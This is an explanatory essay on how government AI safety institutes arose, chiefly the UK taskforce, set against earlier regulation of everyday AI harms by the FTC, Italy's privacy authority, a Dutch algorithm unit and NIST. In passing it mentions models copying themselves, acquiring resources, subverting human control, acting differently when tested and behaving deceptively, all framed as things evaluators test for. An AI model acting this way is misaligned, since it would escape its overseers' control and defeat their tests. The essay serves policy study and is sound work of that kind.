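# Where government AI safety institutes came from, and whether capacity built on everyday AI harms carries over to catastrophic risks

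## The question and the kinds of institution involved

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests the most capable AI models and studies the severe harms they might cause. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counts seven jurisdictions that had such an institute, or something close to it, less than a year later. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025; the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025; and the European Union's AI Office, which has much wider duties.

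Government AI safety bodies have different origins, and few of them grew out of the regulators that already dealt with harm to consumers and citizens. The UK government built a new unit inside a ministry, the US government placed its institute in a standards agency, and the EU added rules for the largest models to a product-safety law. The EU's approach is the closest to having a regulatory origin, although its AI Office was also new.

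A common argument is that governments will be readier for a model that can help someone build a weapon if they first learn to deal with chatbots that mislead customers and hiring software that discriminates. The bodies that test for the worst risks mostly did not grow out of the ones that handled everyday harms, although one might expect that if the argument is right. How far this history counts against the argument depends on what exactly its proponents mean.

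### Harm regulators and frontier-risk bodies

A harm regulator is a public authority with legal powers over injuries that products or services already cause, such as fraud, discrimination, privacy breaches or unsafe goods. Its work often starts with a complaint or an incident and ends in an order, a fine or a settlement. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer-protection authority, brought a case against DoNotPay, a company that advertised its subscription service as a "robot lawyer". The commission alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's. The company agreed to pay $193,000, to warn past subscribers about the limits of the service and to stop making such claims without evidence. To bring the case, the commission needed a law against deceptive practices, lawyers and the company's own advertisements, but it did not need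 to know what an attacker could do with the underlying model.

A frontier-risk body is a public body, or a unit of one, whose task includes assessing severe risks from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The gravest of these are catastrophic risks, which involve mass casualties or comparable damage, for example through AI-assisted weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI systems. The main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. In autumn 2024 the UK and US institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, when no customer had complained and nobody had suffered a loss. To assess its cyber skills, they gave the model software tools and practice challenges with planted weaknesses, then counted how many it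 solved.

Neither institute could have blocked the release. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said from the start that the institute would not be a regulator, certify any system as safe or be responsible for release decisions. Araujo and colleagues see this lack of powers as partly an advantage, because it kept the early institutes small, expert and out of political fights. They also suggest that being part of government helped the institutes negotiate access to models, since companies that refused might be compelled to give it later.

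The two kinds of body partly overlap. Besides weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, the UK government listed "societal impacts" among its institute's early subjects, including privacy harms, biased outputs and systemic discrimination, all of which harm regulators routinely handle. The EU's AI Office enforces rules across the AI market and also evaluates general-purpose models. The risks overlap too, because a model's skill at hacking can help with petty fraud this year and an attack on a power grid later. The survey *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts the risks into five areas and finds that three (crime and misuse, damage to the integrity of information, and failures of critical systems) already cause tangible harm to a considerable extent.

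An institution's capacity is the staff, methods, legal powers, money, access to models and working relationships that let it act. *Foundations for the Future* (2021), an early framework for designing AI governance institutions, treats capacity as one of three axes, alongside purpose and geography. The DoNotPay case and the Claude test drew on different parts of capacity, so it helps to keep those parts separate. The commission had legal powers and didn't need early access to a model, while the institutes had early access but no power to compel anything. The UK government also argued that only governments can run evaluations touching national security, since these require very sensitive knowledge, and a consumer-protection office has little reason to hold such knowledge.

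### The transfer claim

The transfer claim is that capacity built by handling present-day AI harms also helps with catastrophic risks. A prominent source for it is the argument for releasing AI in steps made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) is OpenAI's primary statement of that argument. The company defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.

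OpenAI argued that planning in a vacuum is very difficult because most expert predictions about AI have been wrong. It concluded that a developer should release a series of increasingly powerful systems and learn from their use. Society would learn too, since a gradual transition "gives people, policymakers, and institutions time" to understand the technology, experience its benefits and drawbacks, and put regulation in place. This would happen "while the stakes are relatively low", leaving fewer decisions that the world has only one chance to get right. OpenAI added that institutions "will need to be strengthened with additional capabilities and experience" before they face complex decisions about AGI. Another of its posts, *Our approach to AI safety*, states that society "must have time to update and adjust".

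OpenAI expected society to practise on everyday questions, such as how to combat bias and deal with lost jobs. It did not explain how practice with bias would teach society to judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Regulators who are given time to adapt can also fail to use it. The argument suits OpenAI's business too, since the company sells access to its models. OpenAI did write that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if releases came to empower malicious actors or speed up an unsafe race.

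The transfer claim assumes continuity, since experience with present harms helps most when future dangers resemble them. OpenAI adopted the same assumption in its 2025 document *How we think about safety and alignment*, which contrasted two views of progress. If AGI arrives as a sudden jump, developers can only rehearse for it by treating today's modest systems with exaggerated caution. If it is one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, people learn from each system how to handle the next. OpenAI wrote that it had moved from the first view to the second, though it still called insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

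Soon after the post appeared, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its own history and of moving towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). His complaint about the burden of proof applies to governments as well as companies. Releasing models and learning from the results works only where early mistakes are small enough to recover from.

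OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) has since limited the claim by distinguishing two schools of thought. In the first, AI resembles earlier technologies, people have a chance to adapt, and conventional policy tools should work. In the second, superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) develops and spreads at unprecedented speed. OpenAI did not expect "typical regulation to be able to do much" in that case. It expected instead to work with the executive branches of several countries and with the safety institutes on frontier risks, particularly bioterrorism and self-improving AI.

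During 2026 the argument about gradual release widened into one about "resilience". In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), wrote that society "needs to contend with each successive level of AI capability" and presented resilience as an expansion of the older strategy. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, compared the task with the history of the car, which became broadly beneficial only because societies built seatbelts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests around it. The comparison fails in one respect. Road-safety officials can count crashes, change a rule and count again because crashes are frequent and separate, but a catastrophe from AI would not provide a series of events to learn from in this way.

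Altman and OpenAI have not treated adaptation as enough by itself. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, of 30 November 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. When OpenAI discussed particular institutions, it largely separated frontier safety from everyday harms. In its public policy agenda of June, OpenAI (2026) asked the US Congress to make CAISI the federal government's primary institution for frontier AI safety and to require it to evaluate the most capable models. The agenda covers teen safety, deepfakes and sexual-abuse imagery under separate headings and gives CAISI no role in them. It includes independent assessors for both frontier models and the protection of young users, so separate institutions could still use a common method.

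Other proponents come closer to describing how a transfer might happen. In their TIME essay *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan argued that work on AI's current problems, such as auditing, could help prevent threats of extinction. Independent audits had already exposed bias in facial recognition, and they argued that a strong auditing regime could also catch systems that subvert human control or copy themselves without permission. Legal scholars in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, wrote that serious AI harms, present or future, call for oversight at every stage from design to the adjustments developers make after release, and that many steps against short-term harms are "important first steps for regulating advanced future AI systems". The Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* adds the political argument that safety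 and fairness researchers want many of the same regulations, which are easier to pass if both groups support them together.

Auditing shows both the appeal and the difficulty of the claim that capacity built on everyday harms carries over to catastrophic risks. A bias audit typically compares a system's error rates across groups of people, using records or test images. A test for loss of control has to provoke behaviour that may never have occurred in ordinary use, and the model may act differently when someone is testing it. These measurements have little in common, but outsiders' right to inspect a system and the developer's duty to answer their questions could carry over.

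### Three versions of the claim

Taken most literally, the transfer claim means that the regulators of everyday AI harms themselves become the bodies responsible for frontier risks. An office that fined a company over a misleading chatbot would later test whether models could help people make weapons, perhaps with many of the same staff and under the same statute. OpenAI does not make this strong a claim in any of its statements.

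A looser version requires only that parts of a regulator's capacity move to another body. For example, an investigator might change jobs, an auditing method might be reused, or a legislature might copy consumer law's power to demand documents into a law on frontier models. Brauner and Chan's hopes for auditing fit this version, as does the argument in Lawfare about first steps.

The broadest version concerns governments as a whole. By dealing with AI, officials and legislators learn how fast the models change, whom to call at a company, how far to trust a developer's own figures and what an incident report should contain. OpenAI's language about time and adaptation mostly refers to this kind of learning. Some evidence suggests that it happens slowly. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* found that fewer than 30% of the countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for matters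 such as reporting incidents and sharing near misses. That is low three years after the first institutes were set up, but the figure covers all the assessed countries and may understate what the few with large AI industries have learned.

An institution's origin is direct evidence on the literal version. If a frontier-risk body came out of a ministry or a standards laboratory, then no harm regulator in that country turned into that body. Origin is only partial evidence on the movement of people, methods and powers, because some of these may have arrived in later years. It is almost no evidence on general habits. A government may set up a new unit because its officials have learned, from years of dealing with AI, what the existing regulators lack, but the founding papers might look the same if they had learned nothing. Even on the literal version, a separate origin shows only what governments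 chose, since a regulator with the same money and the same access to models might have done the job well.

### How to establish an origin

Four questions establish where a frontier-risk body came from:

1. Which body was its legal parent? A statute, a decree or a ministerial announcement usually settles this. The answer also helps to explain which powers the new body had on its first day.
2. What purpose does the founding document state? The point to look for is whether the founders wrote about injuries already under way, about severe risks still to come, or about something else, such as standards or innovation.
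3. Where did the first staff and money come from? Recruits from AI companies and universities bring different methods from recruits out of a consumer-protection office, whatever the letterhead.
4. What was the first work? A penalty, a technical standard and a test of a model's cyber skills each point to a different line of descent.

No single criterion is enough to classify an institute, because its stated purpose and actual work can differ. In October 2024 Araujo and colleagues found that the British, American and Japanese institutes had all announced plans for work on evaluations, but only the British one had published significant work on concrete tests. An institute's legal origins can also mislead, because the organisation may be older than its safety role. Singapore gave the role of safety institute to its Digital Trust Centre, which had received its set-up funding in 2022, before any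 country had announced such an institute. The EU's AI Office also has mixed origins. It enforces a product-safety law, as a harm regulator would, and contains an AI safety unit that, like the British institute, deals with general-purpose models.

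## Before the institutes: AI oversight by existing regulators and standards bodies

Several public authorities were already dealing with AI when the UK government announced the first frontier-risk unit, its Foundation Model Taskforce, in April 2023. A US consumer regulator had made a company destroy its algorithms, Italy's privacy authority had just restricted ChatGPT, and a US standards laboratory had been testing face recognition software for two decades. The European Commission had proposed an AI law in 2021, and legislators were still negotiating it. None of these authorities had the job of finding out whether a new model could help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack.

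### The FTC's power over unfair and deceptive practices

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had no statute on AI and relied mainly on section 5 of the FTC Act, which outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. According to the FTC's overview of its powers (2025), a practice is deceptive if it involves a material claim or omission that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

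A consumer case usually starts with a nonpublic investigation. Staff can send a company a civil investigative demand, which compels it to hand over documents, give testimony or answer questions in writing, and a federal court can enforce the demand if the company refuses. If the commissioners have "reason to believe" that the company broke the law, they can issue a complaint. The company either settles by accepting an order or contests the case before an administrative judge. The commission can also ask a court to stop conduct that is under way or about to begin. It generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of section 5, because civil penalties mostly depend on an earlier order or on a rule that already covers the practice.

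The FTC's case against Everalbum, a Californian company with a photo-storage app called Ever, shows how far these powers reached into AI. In 2017 the company added a feature that grouped users' photos by the faces in them. The FTC alleged that Everalbum told users it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on, although it was on by default for most of them and they could not turn it off. The company also combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop face recognition that it sold to businesses. It had promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts but, according to the complaint, kept them.

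The settlement, announced in January 2021, covered models as well as photos. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required Everalbum to destroy any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with biometric data from the app's users. The company had to do this within 90 days and confirm it in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The order runs for 20 years, and the commission may demand records and interview employees who agree to talk. The FTC finalized the settlement that May by a 4–0 vote.

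*Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (Chopra, 2021) called the deletion requirement an important course correction, because earlier settlements had let Google and Facebook keep technology improved with improperly obtained data. Chopra also regretted that Everalbum paid nothing. The commission had settled scores of similar cases without turning those precedents into a rule, so it could not seek a penalty for a first offence.

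A year later the company, renamed Paravision and still selling face recognition technology, reported that it had filed the sworn statements and that its current technology had not been trained on data from the app. The order contained no technical test of whether a surviving model was derived from the deleted photos. The commission had the strong power to remove a model from the market, but it relied on the company's word and records to confirm that the model was gone.

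In July 2023, after the UK had announced its taskforce, the Washington Post published a civil investigative demand that the FTC had sent OpenAI. In the 20-page document, the FTC asked whether the company had used unfair or deceptive practices in handling personal data, or had harmed people's reputations through false statements ChatGPT made about them. It also requested complaints from the public, details of a March 2023 security lapse, and an account of how OpenAI obtained its training data and assessed risks before releasing a model. Those last questions are close to what a frontier-risk body would ask. But the FTC could only get OpenAI's own account of its tests through the demand, and it had brought no public case from it by the end of 2023. A wider FTC inquiry into AI companies became public in 2026.

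The unfairness test leaves some room for graver dangers, because it covers injury that is likely but hasn't happened yet. A lawyer could argue that releasing a model with dangerous skills meets the test. The commission would then have to show that the model was likely to cause consumers substantial injury and that its benefits did not outweigh that injury. To show this, it would need evidence about the model's abilities that nobody at the commission was producing.

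### Italy's restriction of ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT exposed some users' data, setting off the best-known regulatory action against a chatbot. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, opened an inquiry on its own initiative after reading about the bug in the press, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March its president issued an urgent order under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. The order did not name the chatbot's abilities as the problem, but OpenAI could hardly run the service without processing such data. OpenAI blocked access for users in Italy and offered to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

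The two sides met by video on 5 April. Six days later the authority set its terms, and the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists nine measures. OpenAI had until 30 April to carry out the first seven:

- It had to publish a notice explaining how it used personal data to train its algorithms, addressed also to people who had never used ChatGPT, and show users a link to the notice when they signed up or returned.
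- It had to give people in Italy online tools to object to the use of their data, and to have false statements about themselves corrected or, where that was technically impossible, their data erased.
- It had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal ground for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead.
- It had to ask users their age and turn away those who said they were minors.

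The other two measures were a plan for real age verification, due by 31 May, and a public information campaign in the Italian media, due to start by 15 May.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. ANSA (2023), the Italian news agency, reported the authority's statement that OpenAI had given users and non-users more information and accessible ways to exercise their rights. The regulator had used an ordinary privacy law to obtain changes to one of the world's most widely used AI products in about a month. None of its nine measures required a test of what the underlying model could do for a malicious user, and privacy law gave it no reason to ask for one.

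The formal case took much longer and ended badly for the authority. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had not reported the March breach to it and had begun processing people's data for training without first identifying a legal basis. By then, the Irish data protection authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's establishment in the EU, as of 15 February 2024. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country of a company's main or only EU establishment leads cross-border cases.

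The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 for that reason. The Italian authority had argued that it kept jurisdiction over violations completed before February 2024 and that Ireland was responsible only for continuing ones. The GDPR has no rule for a company that sets up in the EU partway through a case, so the court relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. It read the opinion as covering any case without a final decision. The court held that Italy had opened its proceedings lawfully in January 2024 but should have transferred them to Ireland a few weeks later. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) reports that the court never examined whether OpenAI had broken the privacy rules.

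The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), a commentary written just after the ruling, notes that authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany also opened investigations in 2023, and that none had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period. It still judges that the 2023 restriction worked, because the regulator forced OpenAI to change its product within weeks. The regulator was much more effective when it could threaten to keep a popular service out of the country than when it had to defend a penalty in court.

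### The Dutch algorithm unit

The Netherlands offers the clearest case of an oversight body created in response to harm. Over more than a decade, its tax administration wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded the money back, driving many into serious debt. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that the administration's system for selecting risky applications had used whether the applicant was Dutch as an indicator, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. That December the authority announced a €2.75 million fine for the tax administration, and the parties forming the next government agreed to create a supervisor for algorithms.

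That supervisor began work in January 2023 as a unit inside the same data protection authority. Its job was to spot risks that cut across sectors, bring the existing supervisors together and help them interpret the rules consistently. The government gave it €1 million for 2023, rising to €3.6 million by 2026. The supervisors of banks, health care and workplaces kept their responsibilities.

By all four criteria for an institution's origin, the Dutch unit grew out of the regulation of everyday harms. Its parent was a harm regulator, its stated purpose was to protect people from discriminatory and opaque algorithms, its money came through the regulator's budget, and its first work was to map the risks of systems already in use. So a government can build a new AI body directly on its experience of a past harm. From that experience, the Dutch unit learned to ask who appears in the data, which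 groups a system flags, and whether an official can explain the result. It had no mandate or laboratory for testing frontier models.

### The UK white paper of March 2023

The UK planned to leave AI to its existing regulators rather than create a new one. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set out the plan in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper published on 29 March 2023. The plan included no new law at first. Regulators, such as those for workplace safety, medicines, data protection and competition, would apply five principles within their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the ability to contest a decision. Central government would monitor how this worked and watch for risks that no regulator covered.

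The white paper included existential risks from artificial general intelligence and biosecurity risks among the unlikely but high-impact risks that central government should assess. It also discussed foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, and concluded that regulating them specifically would be premature and might stifle innovation.

This arrangement leaves a gap because each regulator covers only particular uses of AI. A medicines regulator acts when a model becomes part of a medical device, and a workplace regulator acts when an employer uses one. A general-purpose model that has finished training but has no product built on it yet falls largely outside their remits, although it may already have its most dangerous abilities. Less than four weeks after the white paper, the government announced a taskforce for these models.

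### NIST's tests of face recognition

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a laboratory within the US Department of Commerce, had no power to punish anyone, but it knew how to test other people's software. Its Face Recognition Vendor Test began in 2000 and followed a Defense Department programme of the 1990s. Developers volunteer their software, including prototypes not yet on sale. NIST runs it on photographs the developers never see, counts the errors and publishes each result under the developer's name.

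In December 2019 Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, three NIST researchers, used this machinery to study a harm that had become a public controversy. Their *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* examined whether the software made more mistakes with some groups of people than with others. They tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, drawn from police mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. Where the files did not record race, the researchers used country of birth as a stand-in.

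Face recognition software gives a pair of photos a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above a chosen threshold. A false positive is a match between photos of two different people, which can let an impostor through or bring suspicion on an innocent person. A false negative is a failure to match two photos of the same person. The researchers held the threshold fixed and compared error rates across groups to see which groups the software misidentified more often.

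For many algorithms, false positives in one-to-one matching were 10 to 100 times more frequent for Asian and African American faces than for white faces. Among the US mugshots, American Indians had the highest false positive rates. Women had more false positives than men, though this gap was smaller. False negatives varied less, often by a factor below three. Several algorithms developed in Asia showed no such gap between Asian and white faces. This suggested that the training data mattered, but the researchers had no access to that data and did not establish the cause. The algorithms differed widely, and some of the most accurate had small gaps.

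The study is good evidence that a government laboratory can measure an everyday AI harm well, but weaker evidence that the harm created the capacity. NIST had been running these tests for nearly two decades, largely because security and law-enforcement agencies wanted to know which products worked, and those agencies supplied the photographs. When concern about bias grew, NIST applied its existing capacity to a new question. The division of labour between NIST and the FTC was also sharp. NIST's tests measured how accurately software matched faces, and Paravision advertises its high ranking in them in its compliance report. The tests did not cover where the company had obtained the faces it trained on, which the FTC investigated in a consumer-protection case.

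### A proposal to monitor AI development

In 2021, two years before the first frontier-risk unit, Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that governments needed a standing ability to measure AI. Companies knew what their systems could do and where the field was heading, they wrote, while officials depended on outside experts, occasional reports and the companies themselves. Rules written on that basis would tend to arrive late or address the wrong problem.

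They proposed that governments invest in continuously measuring AI systems' capabilities and effects on society, using their own technical staff. Governments could begin with small pilot projects, such as checking which people are missing from widely used datasets, or holding competitions that make progress in a field easier to track. The same staff and infrastructure would help governments address present harms and give them early warning of new capabilities.

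Whittlestone and Clark's transfer claim is more specific than OpenAI's appeal to time and adaptation, because they say what would carry over. Their proposal also differs from giving regulators more AI cases. A regulator learns about the systems that come up in complaints, press reports or its own inspections, whereas Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to look at the whole field before anything had gone wrong. NIST's vendor tests came close to this for a single technology, but no government was doing it for large language models.

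### Access, clearances and staff in April 2023

No regulator had an arrangement to examine frontier models before release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Its system card, the safety document published with the model, describes testing during that period by more than 50 outside experts and by the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit that checked whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. It does not describe testing by a government body. Legal limits only partly explain this, at least in the United States. The FTC can order companies to answer questions for a general study without suspecting an offence, so it could have asked about unreleased models. NIST was already receiving prototypes, but only of face recognition software and only from developers who chose to send them.

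Some standards bodies and regulators already had staff with security clearances. NIST has long worked with the National Security Agency on cryptography, and Britain's nuclear regulator vets its staff because it oversees the security of nuclear sites. But there is no evidence in the cases up to April 2023 that any cleared staff applied classified knowledge of weapons to an AI model. The Everalbum order, the Italian measures and the Dutch investigation all relied on company records, public statements and personal data, none of which required a clearance.

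Technical staff were scarce. The FTC set up an Office of Technology only in February 2023, to support investigators across all its consumer and competition work. The Dutch unit had a first-year budget of €1 million, and the UK white paper acknowledged that regulators differed widely in their AI expertise. NIST had experienced measurement scientists, but testing a language model for dangerous skills differs from testing face recognition, where each pair of photos has a correct answer. The tester has to devise the tasks and get the model to perform at its best. In early 2023 few people outside the AI companies had tried this, so a ministry starting from nothing would face the same shortage as a regulator.

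## 2023: The UK sets up a new unit outside its regulators

UK AISI began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the UK government funded in April 2023. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute on 2 November. Ministers also changed what they wanted from it. In the spring they mainly wanted it to build national capability in AI and bring the technology into public services. By the autumn its researchers were studying whether models could help people carry out cyberattacks and biological attacks.

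### A taskforce for national capability

The AI Council, a group of outside experts that advised ministers, had been asking for a national plan on large language models since December 2022, shortly after the release of ChatGPT. A few large companies dominated the technology, and the council feared that the UK would find it harder to catch up each year. Lawrence, Goldstaub and colleagues (2023) listed seven functions that a national capability should serve in *The UK foundation models opportunity*, a briefing for ministers. They put rigorous testing of the models first and access for national security last. The functions in between included economic growth, public-sector adoption and open research. They also asked for more support for regulators, only some of which had invested in their own AI skills.

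The UK government had already announced the taskforce in March 2023, in the Integrated Review Refresh, an update of its foreign and security policy. The new body's job was to help "advance UK sovereign capability in foundation models". The announcement is in a chapter on gaining an advantage over other countries and contains nothing about safety.

On 24 April, the UK government announced the taskforce's first £100 million. According to *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the taskforce would invest the money in infrastructure for foundation models and in procurement for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Ministers expected gains in health care, education and productivity. They modelled the taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce of the Covid-19 pandemic, which had secured vaccines quickly while the medicines regulator decided whether they were safe to use. Rishi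 Sunak, the prime minister, left open whether the taskforce would build a British model, telling Tech Monitor that ministers were considering a mixture of things, including "looking at building foundation models".

In its April plan, the government also wanted the UK to be "a global standard bearer for AI safety", and Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, called safety and reliability the greatest capability the country could develop. But she gave a commercial reason, that businesses and the public would adopt the technology only if they trusted it. In its announcement, the government did not mention weapons or loss of control, or discuss discrimination or fraud. At this point the taskforce was closer to an industrial policy than to a harm regulator or a frontier-risk body.

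### What changed between April and September

Public warnings about AI were growing in spring 2023. Elon Musk and other well-known technology figures had backed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The IBTimes UK's *British government announces £100 million investment into new AI Taskforce* mentions the letter, but treats the taskforce as part of the race to develop AI rather than a response to the warnings. At the end of May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

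On 24 May, Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, quoted in The National (2023), covered risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Only a month earlier, the government had presented the taskforce chiefly as a way to promote growth and improve public services.

In early June the government announced that it would host the first global summit on AI safety that autumn, as UKTN (2023) reported. In the UK government's *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), given on 12 June, Sunak said that the taskforce's £100 million meant the UK was dedicating "more funding to AI safety than any other government". Ministers had promised the same £100 million for infrastructure and procurement in April.

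Sunak also announced that the three companies would give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. No regulator had such access at the time. The government obtained it for the taskforce through the prime minister's direct dealings with the three chief executives, not through earlier work on everyday harms. It had no statute or inspection power behind the arrangement, so the companies remained free to decide what access meant in practice.

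A week later the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as the taskforce's chair. He had founded the concert service Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. Hogarth took the job unpaid and agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* describes safety research before the summit as a key focus for the months ahead.

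The AI Council, an older advisory body, disappeared during the same period. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, had urged the government to dissolve it and have the taskforce report directly to the prime minister. By September, Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning who had led the council's work on foundation models, was speaking of the council in the past tense. Hogarth reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary.

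So much happened between late April and mid-June that it is hard to say which event most changed the taskforce's purpose. The summit probably mattered a lot, because it gave the taskforce a deadline and an international audience. When ministers renamed the taskforce in September, they told the UK Parliament that the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating "systems which could pose significant risks to public safety and global security".

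### The advisers and the first recruits

The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its first progress report on the day the taskforce was renamed. Hogarth, who wrote the report, called the taskforce a start-up inside government, although it was legally part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and followed the department's rules on spending and appointments. DSIT had decided in its March white paper to leave AI to existing regulators.

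The report introduced seven advisers:

- Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, is one of the pioneers of deep learning.
- Paul Christiano co-founded the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit that had tested GPT-4 before its release, and had earlier led a team at OpenAI.
- Anne Keast-Butler was director of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.
- Matt Collins was deputy national security adviser for intelligence, defence and security.
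- Alex van Someren was chief scientific adviser for national security.
- Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising family doctor, chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges.
- Matt Clifford, an investor, chaired a government research funding agency and represented the prime minister in preparing the summit.

Hogarth also named six people who were on the working team or joining it. Yarin Gal came from Oxford as research director, and David Krueger, of Cambridge, helped plan the research. Nitarshan Rajkumar had interrupted his PhD to join the department in April. Ollie Ilott, the taskforce's director, came from the prime minister's private office and had earlier run the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang came on secondment from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops new forms of governance for technology.

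The table sorts these 13 people by the post they held when they joined. It leaves out Hogarth himself.

| Previous or current post | Advisory board | Working team |
|---|---|---|
| Harm regulator | 0 | 0 |
| AI company | 0 | 0 |
| University | 1 | 3 |
| National security | 3 | 0 |
| Non-profit organisation | 1 | 2 |
| Elsewhere in central government | 0 | 1 |
| Medicine or investment | 2 | 0 |

The zero for AI companies understates their influence. Christiano had worked at OpenAI, and the rest of the research team, whom Hogarth did not name, included people who had worked at DeepMind and Microsoft. Others had worked at Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, both non-profits concerned with severe risks, or at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research centre. Hogarth did not say how many had worked at each, but none of the employers he listed was a regulator.

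Two advisers had some connection to everyday harms. Collins had worked on online harms and crime reduction earlier in his civil service career, and Hogarth said he had brought in Stokes-Lampard to represent doctors whose patients arrive with a diagnosis from ChatGPT. The count also leaves out the ordinary civil servants who worked alongside the researchers, some of whom may have worked on data protection or online safety. Still, the count is fairly strong evidence that the taskforce's technical skill came from universities, non-profits and AI companies, and that its knowledge of threats came from the security services.

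By Hogarth's account, when he arrived in June, DSIT had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Rajkumar, who had three years of experience. Eleven weeks later, the team had a combined total of more than 50 years of experience in frontier AI research. Hogarth presented this figure as a measure of "state capacity", although combined years of experience are a weak measure of what a team can do. The taskforce also arranged computing power with the prime minister's data science team so that researchers could work on the models directly.

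The unit also borrowed expertise from outside. ARC Evals, the testing team at Christiano's non-profit, agreed to help assess risks from models just beyond those already released. Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, took on the overlap between hacking and AI, and Siddarth and Huang were to develop evaluations of social effects. By 30 October, the unit had 150 years of collective experience and 11 partner organisations, working on biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour by models, Hogarth (2023) reported in *Second progress report*. techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* lists nine partners by name, none of them a regulator.

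### Objections in the House of Lords

Five days after the first progress report, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee questioned Hogarth about these choices. Its *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records the most detailed public argument from that period about the taskforce's purpose.

Hogarth said his core objective was to build state capacity. He argued that private companies were now developing the most advanced AI and that the government should not leave them "marking their own homework" on safety. He was spending the taskforce's money mainly on hiring AI researchers, although ministers had said in April that it would go into infrastructure and procurement. He had ten researchers with frontier expertise so far, and recruiting them was hard because private employers offered ten times the pay.

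Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer, pointed out that the advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. She contrasted it with the 1980s inquiry, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, that led to Britain's law on fertility treatment and embryo research. Harding and several colleagues had just spent months on online safety, and she asked how the taskforce would protect vulnerable people in everyday life. She also doubted that AI researchers alone could build effective guardrails.

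Hogarth called this a "sequencing challenge". He said he had put national security first because experts were warning of serious increases in risk there, and that he would build capacity in other areas in parallel. He also disputed the contrast between security and everyday life, arguing that ordinary patients had suffered from a national security failure when the WannaCry cyberattack hit the National Health Service. He said the attack had cost £90 million and disrupted more than 80 hospital trusts.

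If Hogarth was right about WannaCry, preparing for large attacks also protects people from everyday harm. The transfer claim is the reverse, that capacity built on everyday harms carries over to catastrophic risks. Hogarth was building the capacity for severe risks first and expected to broaden it later.

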